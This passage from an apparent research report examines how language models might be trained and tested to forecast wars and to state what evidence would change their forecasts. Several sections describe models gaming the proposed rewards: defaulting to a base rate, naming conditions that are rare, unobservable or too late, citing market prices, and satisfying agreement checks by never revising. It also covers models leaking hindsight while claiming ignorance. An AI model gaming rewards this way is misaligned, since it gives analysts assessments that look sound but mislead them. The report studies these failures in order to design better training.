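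A more troubling objection, from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for its market questions. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard by August 2026, including the superforecasters, none demonstrably beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. A system that copied the price would have done better than most of them. Murphy's experiments support this. A baseline with no language model, which used market prices where they existed and past frequencies elsewhere, scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Of the four AI agents in the comparison, only Murphy's own beat it by a statistically significant margin. Matching superforecasters on these questions is still an achievement, but it is little evidence of how well a system would forecast a secret military build-up, where there is no market price to copy.

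It's also uncertain whether parity holds for conflict. ForecastBench includes questions generated from ACLED's counts of political violence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement doesn't give a separate score for them. Metaculus's tournaments mix geopolitical questions with questions on economics, sport, technology and other topics, so an overall tie could hide a gap on questions about war.

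Tests on conflict alone have mostly used weaker models and no human experts. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), two models from 2024 predicted whether violence would escalate, at first without any current evidence. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little news coverage, but violence escalated in only 53. GPT-4o missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia. A current model with a search tool should do far better, but these results show that a forecaster can default to one answer for a whole country.

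### Good calibration without much insight

A less crude version of the same habit can get an excellent calibration score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, including geopolitical ones, and tested it on 965 others. They used the method of *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which the model sees only information from before a cutoff and a separate system uses later news to determine the outcome. They repeated the training with five proper scores as the reward. The table gives three of them, and its last row adds an imaginary forecaster who always answers 27%, the share of training events that happened.

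| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.75 |
| A score that mostly penalises errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.74 |
| Always 27% | 0.204 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

"Ranking" is the probability that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.50 is no better than chance. All five rewards are proper, so under ideal training they would produce the same forecasts. Limited training never reaches that ideal, so the resulting forecasters differed somewhat. The smallest differences may be due to chance, since the main comparison used one training run per reward.

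The imaginary forecaster has by far the best calibration but cannot tell one question from another. The trained models forecast much better than that, as their Brier scores show. But training with the log score cut calibration error by 60% while improving the ranking by only about two points. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often. Much of what they learned may have been that most events people ask about don't happen, which is useful to know but gives no insight into any particular event.

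A model can take the same shortcut in conflict forecasting. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The question in each case is whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed 130% of their recent level, and they did in 21% of cases. A model that answered 21% every time would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with a Brier score of 0.166. But it would give the same answer just before an offensive as in a quiet week, and no report could change it. If asked what evidence would change its forecast, the model might write a convincing list of indicators, even though the only honest answer would be "nothing".

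Two models that forecast well can both give a 20% probability of conflict on 1 March but respond very differently to a later report of field hospitals. Scoring the 1 March forecasts can't reveal this difference. Training on forecasts from several dates can reward the model that responds better, but only if the field hospitals appear and the models forecast again afterwards.

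## Training models to state falsification conditions

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a language model to say what evidence would change its forecast of a war. Researchers have trained models in several of the skills this requires, but separately and on material such as flight bookings, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions. Training that combines these skills in a conflict assessment has been designed but not yet carried out.

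### Four numbers and a date

A program has to be able to grade the output, which rules out conditions such as "a significant change in Arvenian force posture". For the version of the Arvenian case that starts with a 20% chance of invasion, the model could fill in a form like this:

| Part of the form | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and its probability | Arvenia invades Belmark by 30 April: 20% |
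| Condition, with a date | By 20 April, satellite pictures show at least two field hospitals within 30 km of the border |
| Chance of seeing it | 22% |
| Probability of invasion if seen | 64% |
| Probability of invasion if not seen | 8% |

Like the questions that Turtel and colleagues used to train forecasters, the condition specifies an event and a deadline. The probability entered on the form is the chance that somebody will see the hospitals, which is lower than the chance that they will be there, because Arvenia may hide them or clouds may cover them. The date of 20 April leaves Belmark ten days to react.

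The form has no field for a likelihood ratio because the ratio can be calculated from the four numbers. They imply that satellites would spot hospitals before 70% of invasions and during 10% of bluffs, which gives a ratio of 7.

Trainers could grade a completed form by how closely it resembles expert examples, whether its four numbers are coherent, how well it matches the model's later answers, or how it compares with what later happens in the world. A model can do well on any one of these measures and still produce bad conditions.

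### Imitating examples

The simplest method is to collect good examples and adjust the model's weights until it is likely to produce similar text. Good examples are scarce, though. ICD 203 doesn't require numbers, so published assessments rarely show how far an indicator would move a judgment. When British analysts listed 68 indicators in the ACH experiment, 27 could have pointed either way. A model trained on such lists would learn to write ambiguous indicators too.

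A model might also copy details from its training examples that don't fit the case. After a hundred examples of land wars, it might list field hospitals near the border for a dispute between two island states. Ye and colleagues included worked examples of revisions in their forecasting agent's instructions, and repeatedly warned it not to reuse the figures. In one example, a new article repeats a report that the agent has already counted, so the agent should not revise its forecast. This example would be useful in any training set. Experts asked for memorable cases would probably leave it out, and a model that saw only memorable cases might learn to revise every time.

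The best evidence for imitation comes from a task where a program can calculate the right revision. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) had models play a booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. It had to infer from these choices how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model chose correctly 37% of the time after both the first and last rounds, barely better than chance.

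The researchers then trained copies of the model on two sets of conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user wanted. In the other, the assistant was a program that applied Bayes' rule and so often guessed wrong in the early rounds. These are Gemma's results after the last round:

| Task | No training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
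|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The program itself reached 81% on flights. Training on its guesses improved the model more than training on the correct answers did, even though many of the guesses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because a model that imitates educated guesses can learn to stay uncertain while there is little evidence. An example for 1 March should therefore give 20% even if Arvenia went on to invade. Experts who write their examples after the crisis will find that hard, because they know how it ended.

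This kind of imitation seems to go deeper than wording. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same models' choices and internal activity. The model trained on the program's guesses made the same choice as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When the first model chose differently from the program, it gave about three times as much probability to the program's second choice as to the program's last. The researchers could also partly read the first model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. Transplanting those beliefs into the second model improved its choices, though not to the first model's level.

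No program can calculate the right revision for a real war, but trainers could invent thousands of crises, set the probability of every observation themselves, calculate the four numbers exactly, and train the model to copy them. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to real crises. It carried over from flights to hotels and shopping in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, but those tasks all involve inferring one person's tastes from their choices.

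Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to imitate a Bayesian program on three puzzles: working out hidden logic circuits, a user's taste in films, and a secret word. At every turn the program picked the question expected to reveal the most, and the model learned to ask similar questions and write down its current beliefs. After training, it solved 93% of the circuit puzzles, up from none, and needed 3.4 guesses per secret word, down from 32. But when they left one puzzle out of the training, the model showed little skill at it, and a conflict file differs from all three puzzles more than they differ from each other.

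Li, Chang and Garcia also tested a shortcut that will tempt developers: letting a bigger language model write the examples. Models trained on examples from a Llama with 70 billion weights did clearly worse than those trained on examples from the Bayesian program. That Llama is weak by current standards, so a newer teacher might do better. On the film puzzle, having the model write out its beliefs before making a recommendation also helped a great deal. By analogy, a model might fill in the Arvenian form more accurately if it first wrote down the 70% and the 10% and then worked out the 64%.

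### Making the four numbers fit together

The four numbers have to satisfy the averaging rule. Here they do, because 22% of 64 plus 78% of 8 is about 20, the probability the model started with. A program can check this immediately, without expert review or a known outcome, and training can penalise any difference.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this rule and nine others on real forecasting questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. OpenAI's o1-mini broke it in nearly half of all cases, by a margin comparable to giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. The problem has persisted in newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against models' forecasts of events built from stock returns. They found substantial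 incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse. An analyst could test for this effect by adding an irrelevant paragraph to the file, such as one about Arvenia's wheat harvest.

Paleka and colleagues asked for each probability separately, and trainers would have to do the same. A model that writes all four numbers in one answer can choose three freely and calculate the fourth, so passing the check would show only that it can do arithmetic.

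Even across separate sessions, coherence is a poor guide to accuracy here. On questions from forecasting websites, Paleka and colleagues compared how badly forecasters broke each rule with how poor their Brier scores were. The correlation was 0.92 for a simpler rule about conditional probabilities. For the averaging rule it was 0.20, and on questions drawn from news articles it was −0.11. (A second measure of the violations gave 0.77 and 0.06.) They also built a procedure that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent. It improved consistency on whichever rule it enforced, least of all on the averaging rule, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on the other rules or the forecasts' accuracy.

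That procedure did not change the model's weights. Kim and colleagues did train a small Llama model for a related kind of coherence, penalising it when its probabilities drifted as it answered the same question repeatedly. This reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. The result is useful, but it covers only cases where the model receives no new information.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the averaging rule, and warn that a model trained for consistency could satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. On the Arvenian form, a model could write 20% whether or not hospitals are seen. It could also write 5% if they are seen and 24% if they aren't, which is coherent but moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

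### Matching the announcement to the later answer

Suppose a model says that a report of field hospitals would move its probability of conflict to 64%, but its answers average 35% when trainers put such a report into several fresh contexts. Training could penalise the 29-point gap.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, showed that a simpler version of this works. They gave a Qwen model with 8 billion weights multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained a copy to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. The trained copy got both parts right 83% of the time. The untrained model did so only 9% of the time, largely because it hardly ever predicted a change, although removing the hint changed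 the answer in about half the cases.

The task was much easier than the Arvenian one because the hint was already in the prompt, there were only four possible answers, and the model never had to come up with evidence itself. The researchers also kept the original model as the prediction target, so the trained copy was describing the model as it was before training. An agency would use the trained model, so it would have to measure the gap again after training.

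A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same task, predicted the Qwen model's answers only 58% of the time. Li, Guo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack. Other evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than another model's. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. An agency could work with either result, because if self-knowledge doesn't help, a separate model could learn to predict the forecaster's responses and fill in the form for it.

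*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a training method closer to what Arvenia needs. The researchers run a model on pairs of slightly different inputs. A second model reads the first model's reasoning about one input and predicts its answer to the other. Training then favours reasoning that leads to correct predictions, and a language model rewrites some of the failed reasoning to supply more good examples. The researchers report that this made the model's answers easier to predict from its reasoning. For a conflict assessment, the altered input would be the file with the hospital report added.

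Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, one with nearly 400 billion weights, to explain unusual behaviour in ordinary conversations. They checked whether the explanations helped other models predict what the Qwen models would do if the prompt changed. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because training had taught the Qwen models to make confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. An experienced analyst is presumably a strong predictor, so she might do better to ignore such statements.

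Agreement between the announcement and the later answer also doesn't show that either is right. Trainers can close the 29-point gap by lowering the announcement to 35% or by raising the later answer to 64%. Li, Guo and colleagues changed only the prediction. They suggest that others might instead train a model's behaviour to match its explanation when the explanation describes what the model ought to do. That would improve the answer in the Arvenian case, because 64% is correct. But if the model had announced 5%, the same training would have made its answer much worse by lowering it from 35% to 5%, and removing the disagreement would have made the error harder to notice.

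If training adjusts both the change a model predicts in its assessment and the change it then makes, the easiest way for the model to be consistent is to predict no change and make none. It can do nearly as well by predicting a change and then making it after any report, so trainers would also need to penalise a model that changes its assessment just as much after a control report, such as another sighting of massed troops.

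### Scoring the branch that happened

Outcomes can show which forecast was better, though a single outcome can mislead. In this example, satellites have spotted the hospitals and the true chance of invasion is 64%. If Arvenia invades, the announced forecast of 64% has a squared error of 0.13 and the later answer of 35% has one of 0.42. If Arvenia doesn't invade, the errors are 0.41 and 0.12, so the worse forecast gets the better score. On average, the announced forecast's squared error is lower by 0.084, the square of the 29-point gap between the two.

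If satellites spot no hospitals by 20 April, trainers can score the 8% but will never learn what would have followed a sighting. Honest answers are still the best policy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) contains a proof that if a score is proper for ordinary forecasts, it remains proper when applied only to the branch that occurs. But the incentive shrinks with the chance of that branch:

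expected cost of an error = chance of the branch × (stated probability − true probability)²

A 29-point error about the hospitals adds 0.22 × 0.084, or about 0.018, to the expected penalty. Even a 50-point error about the intercepted attack order adds only 0.001, because such an order would turn up in about one crisis in 250. A model could therefore write almost anything about rare evidence with little penalty.

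This version of the proof also assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. If Belmark's government reads that hospitals would indicate a 64% chance of invasion, then sees hospitals and mobilises, Arvenia may call off the attack. The 64% will then look too high, and training on enough such cases would teach the model to understate the danger.

Luck is a bigger obstacle, because on these numbers trainers would need about 44 crises in which hospitals are spotted, and so about 200 crises in all, to distinguish a forecast of 64% from one of 35% with reasonable confidence. They would have to rely mostly on ordinary news events, which are plentiful. They could adapt the method in *Future-as-Label*, which compares the log scores of four forecasts for each event, by having the model fill in four forms and scoring whichever branch of each form came true. They could score the model's stated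 chance of seeing the evidence every time, since satellites either spot the hospitals by 20 April or they don't.

The next table compares four models that all start with a 20% chance of invasion and give a 22% chance of seeing hospitals. In this example, the true chance of invasion is 64% after a sighting and 8% otherwise.

| Model | Announced if seen | Announced if not seen | Later answer after a sighting | Gap | Expected Brier score of the announcement |
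|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 64% | 8% | 64% | 0 | 0.106 |
| Timid | 64% | 8% | 35% | 29 points | 0.106 |
| Unmoved | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Backwards | 5% | 24% | 5% | 0 | 0.203 |

All four sets of numbers are coherent. Scoring for agreement penalises only the timid model, whose announcement is correct. Scoring against outcomes would eventually expose the unmoved and backwards models, but it would expose the timid one only if trainers also scored its later answers.

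### Choosing conditions worth stating

So far the trainers could have supplied the condition themselves, but in practice the model should choose it, because an analyst wants to hear about evidence she hasn't thought of. That gives the model several new ways to earn easy rewards. When Mayne and colleagues asked models for any change that would reverse their answers, the models usually proposed a larger change than necessary, and a forecasting model could likewise name full mobilisation. It could also name the intercepted attack order, which is almost never found. Or it could say that its estimate would rise to 95% if the Arvenian president had privately decided to attack, which is reasonable but impossible to check.

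A reward for expected information deals with conditions that are too rare or too weak:

expected information = chance seen × (probability if seen − current probability)² + chance not seen × (probability if not seen − current probability)²

This quantity is 0.054 for the field hospitals and below 0.003 for both massed troops and the attack order. An honest forecaster can expect her Brier score to improve by this amount once she knows whether the evidence appeared. It is also the difference between the accurate model and the unmoved one in the table above.

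A trainer can't rely on the numbers on the form to calculate the reward, because the model could exaggerate them. If it claimed that a sighting would raise its estimate to 90% and that finding nothing would lower it to almost zero, its four numbers would still be coherent and the reward would rise from 0.054 to about 0.14. Calculating the reward from the model's answers in fresh contexts would be safer. If the model answered 35% after a sighting and 16% after a failed search, the reward would be only 0.006. A model might then learn to overreact in fresh contexts, but scoring those answers against outcomes would discourage that.

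The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar with people. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would considerably shift that person's estimate, and offered $1,000 to those whose interviews produced the most valuable questions. The staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction with and without it. These estimates and their starting estimates of extinction are the four numbers on the Arvenian form.

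Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The comparison slightly favors the interview questions, because people on those sites choose questions for many reasons, and it relies on only eight forecasters. More importantly, the researchers measured information by how far the forecasters expected to revise their forecasts. Nobody knows yet whether they will revise them that much, and McCaslin and colleagues list this as something to check when the questions start to resolve in 2030. The study does at least show that people can fill in such a form, and interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

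The institute has since invited the public to forecast some of these questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the extinction question with each of four indicators, so that users can forecast extinction under each outcome of the indicator. The series runs until 2100, which is too late for training, but the same format would work for questions that resolve in weeks.

The measure can give high scores to conditions that would be met too late to be useful. The superforecasters' top-rated question, whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, comes close to describing an early stage of the catastrophe itself. Similarly, the most informative condition for Arvenia is that its troops cross the border by 29 April, which would score nearly the maximum but help nobody. Trainers would therefore have to set a minimum lead time, based on how long Belmark needs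 to respond.

Citing other people's forecasts is another loophole. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, a trained agent had to forecast whether a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". It started at 4% because the word is rare, but later found a high price for "yes" on Polymarket and explicitly used it in its forecast. That was a sensible way to get a good score, but a model could learn to write "if the market price rises above 60%" as its condition for every assessment. Such a condition is observable, fairly likely and informative, but it gives the reader no reason to believe anything about Arvenia. The rules would have to exclude market prices and other published forecasts.

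It is better to require that conditions be observable than to reward observability, because a condition that nobody can check is no use, however informative it would be. The institute's question writers looked for ways a question might resolve wrongly and considered how practical it would be to settle. They also adjusted thresholds when an event seemed almost certain or almost impossible. For Arvenia, a second model that hasn't seen the forecast could identify a source that would show whether each condition had been met. If it couldn't, as with the president's private decision, the trainers would reject the condition.

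The same check should catch wording that contains its own conclusion. The report "Field hospitals arrive in clear preparation for war" would produce a large revision in a fresh context because it includes the conclusion along with the evidence. Whoever writes the report from the condition should describe only what a satellite could show.

Trainers who used all these signals together should probably use outcomes to train the answers that the model gives after reading evidence, and use agreement to train its announcements to match those answers. Holding the later answers fixed during the agreement step would stop the model from producing agreement by refusing to revise. Trainers could also apply the averaging rule across separate sessions to filter out careless forms before running the more expensive tests.

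Those tests would take a lot of compute. Each condition needs a report of a sighting, a report of a failed search and a control report. Sampling ten fresh answers to each report takes 30 runs per condition. If the model fills in four forms per question, with one condition on each, 10,000 training questions would take 1.2 million extra runs. Developers could reduce this by testing a random sample of the forms, but they would have fewer chances to catch a model that had found a new way to game the reward.

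## Testing the outputs on past crises

Testing a model's falsification conditions on past crises is quicker than waiting for new wars. Testers give the model the record of a crisis up to a date before the outcome, then compare its conditions with what happened next. But the outcome is usually in the model's training data. In late January 2022, American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine, and Russia invaded four weeks later. A model trained since then can name blood supplies as an indicator for that crisis without having any skill at warning of war.

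Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches a model that is supposed to forecast it. An analyst asking about Arvenia wants a model that has learned from the events of 2022, so leakage doesn't make the model less useful. It does spoil the test, because even a perfect score on 2022 can't show whether the model would have identified blood supplies as relevant evidence in 2021.

### Asking a model to forget

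The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine models with about 470 resolved questions from Metaculus, telling the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the answers were probably in their training data. The rest had resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but they did much better on the first. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the groups.

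The method worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where a warning analyst most needs it. It closed only 33% of the gap on those questions, compared with 91% on business questions. The researchers suggest that models memorize elections and wars more firmly because the press covers them so heavily.

Reading the models' reasoning usually would not have exposed the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, almost 99% of the explanations did not refer to anything after the pretended date, yet these models had a larger gap in Brier score than the others (0.097 against 0.067). Some models did cite later events. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited parliamentary votes held after the pretended date.

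The 52% may be too high. All the questions used the same pretended date, so a question from 2025 required a forecast two years ahead, while most of the older questions required a shorter one. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Questions from late 2024 fell before the cutoff of a DeepSeek model and after that of GPT-5.1. On those questions, DeepSeek's model scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek's model did slightly worse on questions that neither could have seen. So the leakage is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

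The wording of a question can also leak its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. A tester who asks today whether Arvenia will invade by 2030, and can already grade the answer, makes the same mistake. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw.

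Questions written from old news are often too specific. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the wording hints at the answer. A question about whether Arvenia will shell one named village on 14 March would have the same problem.

Search engines are a third source of leaks, because they rank old pages by what matters now and publishers update pages without changing the date. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with COVID-19. They also found a page dated January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Prize announced that October. The stated training cutoff is unreliable too, because developers publish it as guidance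 for users, not as a guarantee for testers. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

### Newer crises, older models and disguises

A crisis that began after a model's training cutoff is the cleanest test, because the training data can't include accounts of it. But wars between states are rare, so only a handful of crises will qualify for any one model, and even fewer for a comparison of several models. Each crisis is also useful only briefly, since the next generation of models will have been trained on accounts of it.

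Some researchers have trained models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. In principle, a tester could give this model the newspapers of July 1914 and ask what would change its estimate of the chance of a European war. But it learned from only 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, which is very little by modern standards. It got 43% of easy school science questions right, compared with 77% for a modern model about half its size. It can also read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, far less than the file on a modern crisis.

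Later information also gets into training data made from old texts, because libraries stamp and catalogue their books and scanning adds notes. Luo and colleagues point out that Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights and a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936. This happened even though, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scans, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old pages.

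*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers chat models with strict training cutoffs and describes the resulting accuracy as a conservative lower bound. That seems the right way to interpret a test on a past crisis. If a small model trained on nothing later than 2021 had listed blood supplies, that would show the indicator could be found at the time, whereas a model that missed it might just be weak. The available cutoffs are also patchy, as the surveys of such models by Luo and colleagues and in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) include yearly cutoffs from about 2000 onwards and others up to 1963, but none from the 1970s.

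A tester who wants to use a current model can instead hide the identity of the crisis from it. Finance researchers were early users of this method. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes tests with company names removed from news stories, and distinguishes between a name reminding the model of what happened next and a name distracting it with general knowledge of the company. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) also covers a stronger disguise, in which a language model paraphrases the whole text. For a conflict, some of the general knowledge would be worth keeping, because an analyst should know, for example, that a particular president has massed troops twice before and sent them home both times.

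*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) disguised five long-running news stories, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, by replacing every name and shifting all the dates in a story by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify each story, and the researchers released it only if none could confidently name it. Six current models forecast what came next. Their probabilities scored lowest on the conflict, averaging 60 points out of 100. Always answering 50% would earn 50 points.

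When the researchers restored the real names and dates, the scores for probabilities rose by only one point on average. They take this as evidence that memory contributed little. But the scores would also have barely changed if the models had recognised the stories despite the disguise, because the names would then have added nothing new. The check by three auditors makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a story could pass even if an auditor had worked out what type of event it was.

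### A war that came after the cutoff

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested AI models on a war too recent to be in their training data. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting soon spread across the Middle East. The researchers picked 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March, partly by interviewing five people in the region. For each, they compiled a file of earlier news reports, up to about 120,000 tokens long. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used these files to estimate probabilities for 42 questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate.

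The score was 1 minus the average distance between the model's probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on energy supplies and markets (0.79) and worst on the spread of the war to other countries and on political signals (both 0.67). The researchers conclude that models are more reliable when they trace economic consequences than when they interpret ambiguous intentions. That is plausible, and it is discouraging for conflict warning, which depends heavily on judging intentions. However, the score is not a proper scoring rule and favours overconfidence. GPT-5.4 scored lowest, at 0.63, perhaps partly because it was cautious.

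Some individual answers are more informative than the averages. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the five models put the chance of American strikes at between 75% and 90%. In separate sessions, the researchers asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. GPT-5.4 put the chance of this at 60%, although it had put the chance of strikes at 75%. The two questions aren't exact opposites, but a reader who saw only the second answer would have been misled.

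The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which had not happened when the researchers recorded the outcomes. Their scores imply that, on average, they gave withdrawal a probability of 82%. Claude wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely, yet its score implies 66%, perhaps because it counted lesser breaches as withdrawal. A falsification condition worded loosely enough to allow both readings would be useless.

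Li, Li and Zhou warn that the study isn't a conventional benchmark. They recorded whether each event had happened by the time of writing, at least a week later, so some "no" answers may only mean "not yet". They also asked each model each question only once. All 42 questions concern the same war, so a model that expected everything to escalate could have been right on many of them, or wrong on as many if the war had stopped on the second day.

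The files also seem to have included news from after the strikes. Li, Li and Zhou print Claude's full answer on whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February. Its file should have held only articles from before the strikes, but the answer mentions Iranian missile attacks on American bases in five countries and Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment the researchers date to 3 March. Claude put the chance of retaliation at 95%, the highest of the five estimates. Since the war began after Claude's training cutoff, this information must have come from the file, unless Claude guessed it. The most likely explanation is that news sites had updated old articles, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues warned. Li, Li and Zhou do not mention the problem. Tao and colleagues avoided it in their forecasting tests by saving search results as events unfolded.

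Nobody asked the five models what would change their forecasts, but the design would suit that question well. After reading the file for 1 March, a model could state what evidence would change its forecast, and the next file would show which of that evidence had appeared.

### One answer for a whole country

Testing on many countries avoids depending on a single war, but models can make opposite errors in countries with little press coverage and countries with a lot. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation every time in seven countries that get little coverage. English-language media published about 64 articles for each violent event in Israel, and about one for every three or four events in Myanmar. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get the most coverage, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred, including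 Israel's in October 2023.

The study also tested a simple statistical formula that used 11 measures of recent violence and no information about which country a case came from. Across all 660 test cases, it did better than either language model, and the author takes this as proof that the data contain a usable signal. In the seven neglected countries, however, the signal was weak. The formula raised the alarm before 34 of the 53 escalations (64%), but also in 83 of the 157 other cases (53%), which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Llama's ratio was exactly 1 because it raised the alarm every time.

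Adding evidence to the prompts made both language models perform worse overall. The author concludes that the models couldn't interpret it, but the comparison with the formula isn't fair. The models were given three monthly counts of violent events, while the formula used the number of deaths in the latest weeks, which is much closer to what it had to predict. The author also didn't test any models that reason at length. Testers should still copy the study's comparison with a simple formula and its separate results for each group of countries. An overall average would have hidden that Llama gave a single answer for whole countries.

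### Wars and the crises that passed

A test on wars alone can't measure an indicator's likelihood ratio, so each war needs to be paired with at least one crisis that looked similar at the time but passed without war. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 pairs naturally with the spring of 2021, when Russia massed troops near the border and then withdrew many of them. Troops massed in both cases, so a troop buildup would rightly score poorly as an indicator.

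The cases should also be of one kind. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) distinguishes sudden hostile actions, which a single government or group plans, from system shocks such as the popular overthrow of a ruler, which nobody fully controls. An Arvenian invasion would be a sudden hostile action, while Iran's revolution was a system shock. Field hospitals don't help predict revolutions, so testing them on both kinds of case would make them seem a weaker indicator of invasion than they are.

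Each file should end on a day chosen by a rule that anyone could have applied at the time, such as seven days after the first public report that troops were massing. A rule like "ten days before the attack" works only for crises that ended in war. If testers used it for those and picked random days for the peaceful crises, the war files would be tenser because of how the days were chosen, and a model could spot them. Each file should contain everything from a fixed list of news sources, in the versions saved at the time, rather than a historian's collection, because historians tend to keep the documents that turned out to matter.

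The mix of cases also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues found that models were better at rejecting events that didn't happen than at recognising events that did, with average scores of 76 and 60. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 and 46. Such a model would score well on a set with few wars and poorly on a set with many, so testers should report results separately for wars and for crises that stayed peaceful.

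### A score sheet

Four scores would cover most of what a reader needs from a list of conditions:

| Score | What the graders record |
|---|---|
| Diagnosticity | Share of wars in which a condition was met, divided by the share of peaceful crises in which it was met |
| Lead time | Days from the first report that met the condition to the attack |
| Observability | Share of cases in which two graders, using only the file, agree on whether the condition was met |
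| False alarms | Share of peaceful crises in which at least one condition on the list was met |

Diagnosticity is judged for each condition separately, while false alarms are counted across the whole list. Lead time rules out conditions such as troops crossing the border, which come too late to serve as a warning. Graders shouldn't know how a crisis ended, since someone who knows that Arvenia invaded will more easily see "preparations" in an ambiguous report. If the graders are language models, they have the same leakage problem as the model under test.

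To calculate diagnosticity, graders have to look for the same condition in every crisis. But a model will write "two field hospitals within 30 km of the border" for one case and "surgical teams at forward bases" for another, so someone has to group such conditions under a common description before counting them. Testers could also run the fresh-context test on the same files.

Suppose the testers collect ten wars and ten peaceful crises, and an indicator appears in eight of the wars and two of the others. The estimated likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The standard method for a 95% interval works on the logarithm of the ratio:

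standard error = √(1/8 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10) = 0.65

interval = 4 × e^(±1.96 × 0.65), or about 1.1 to 14

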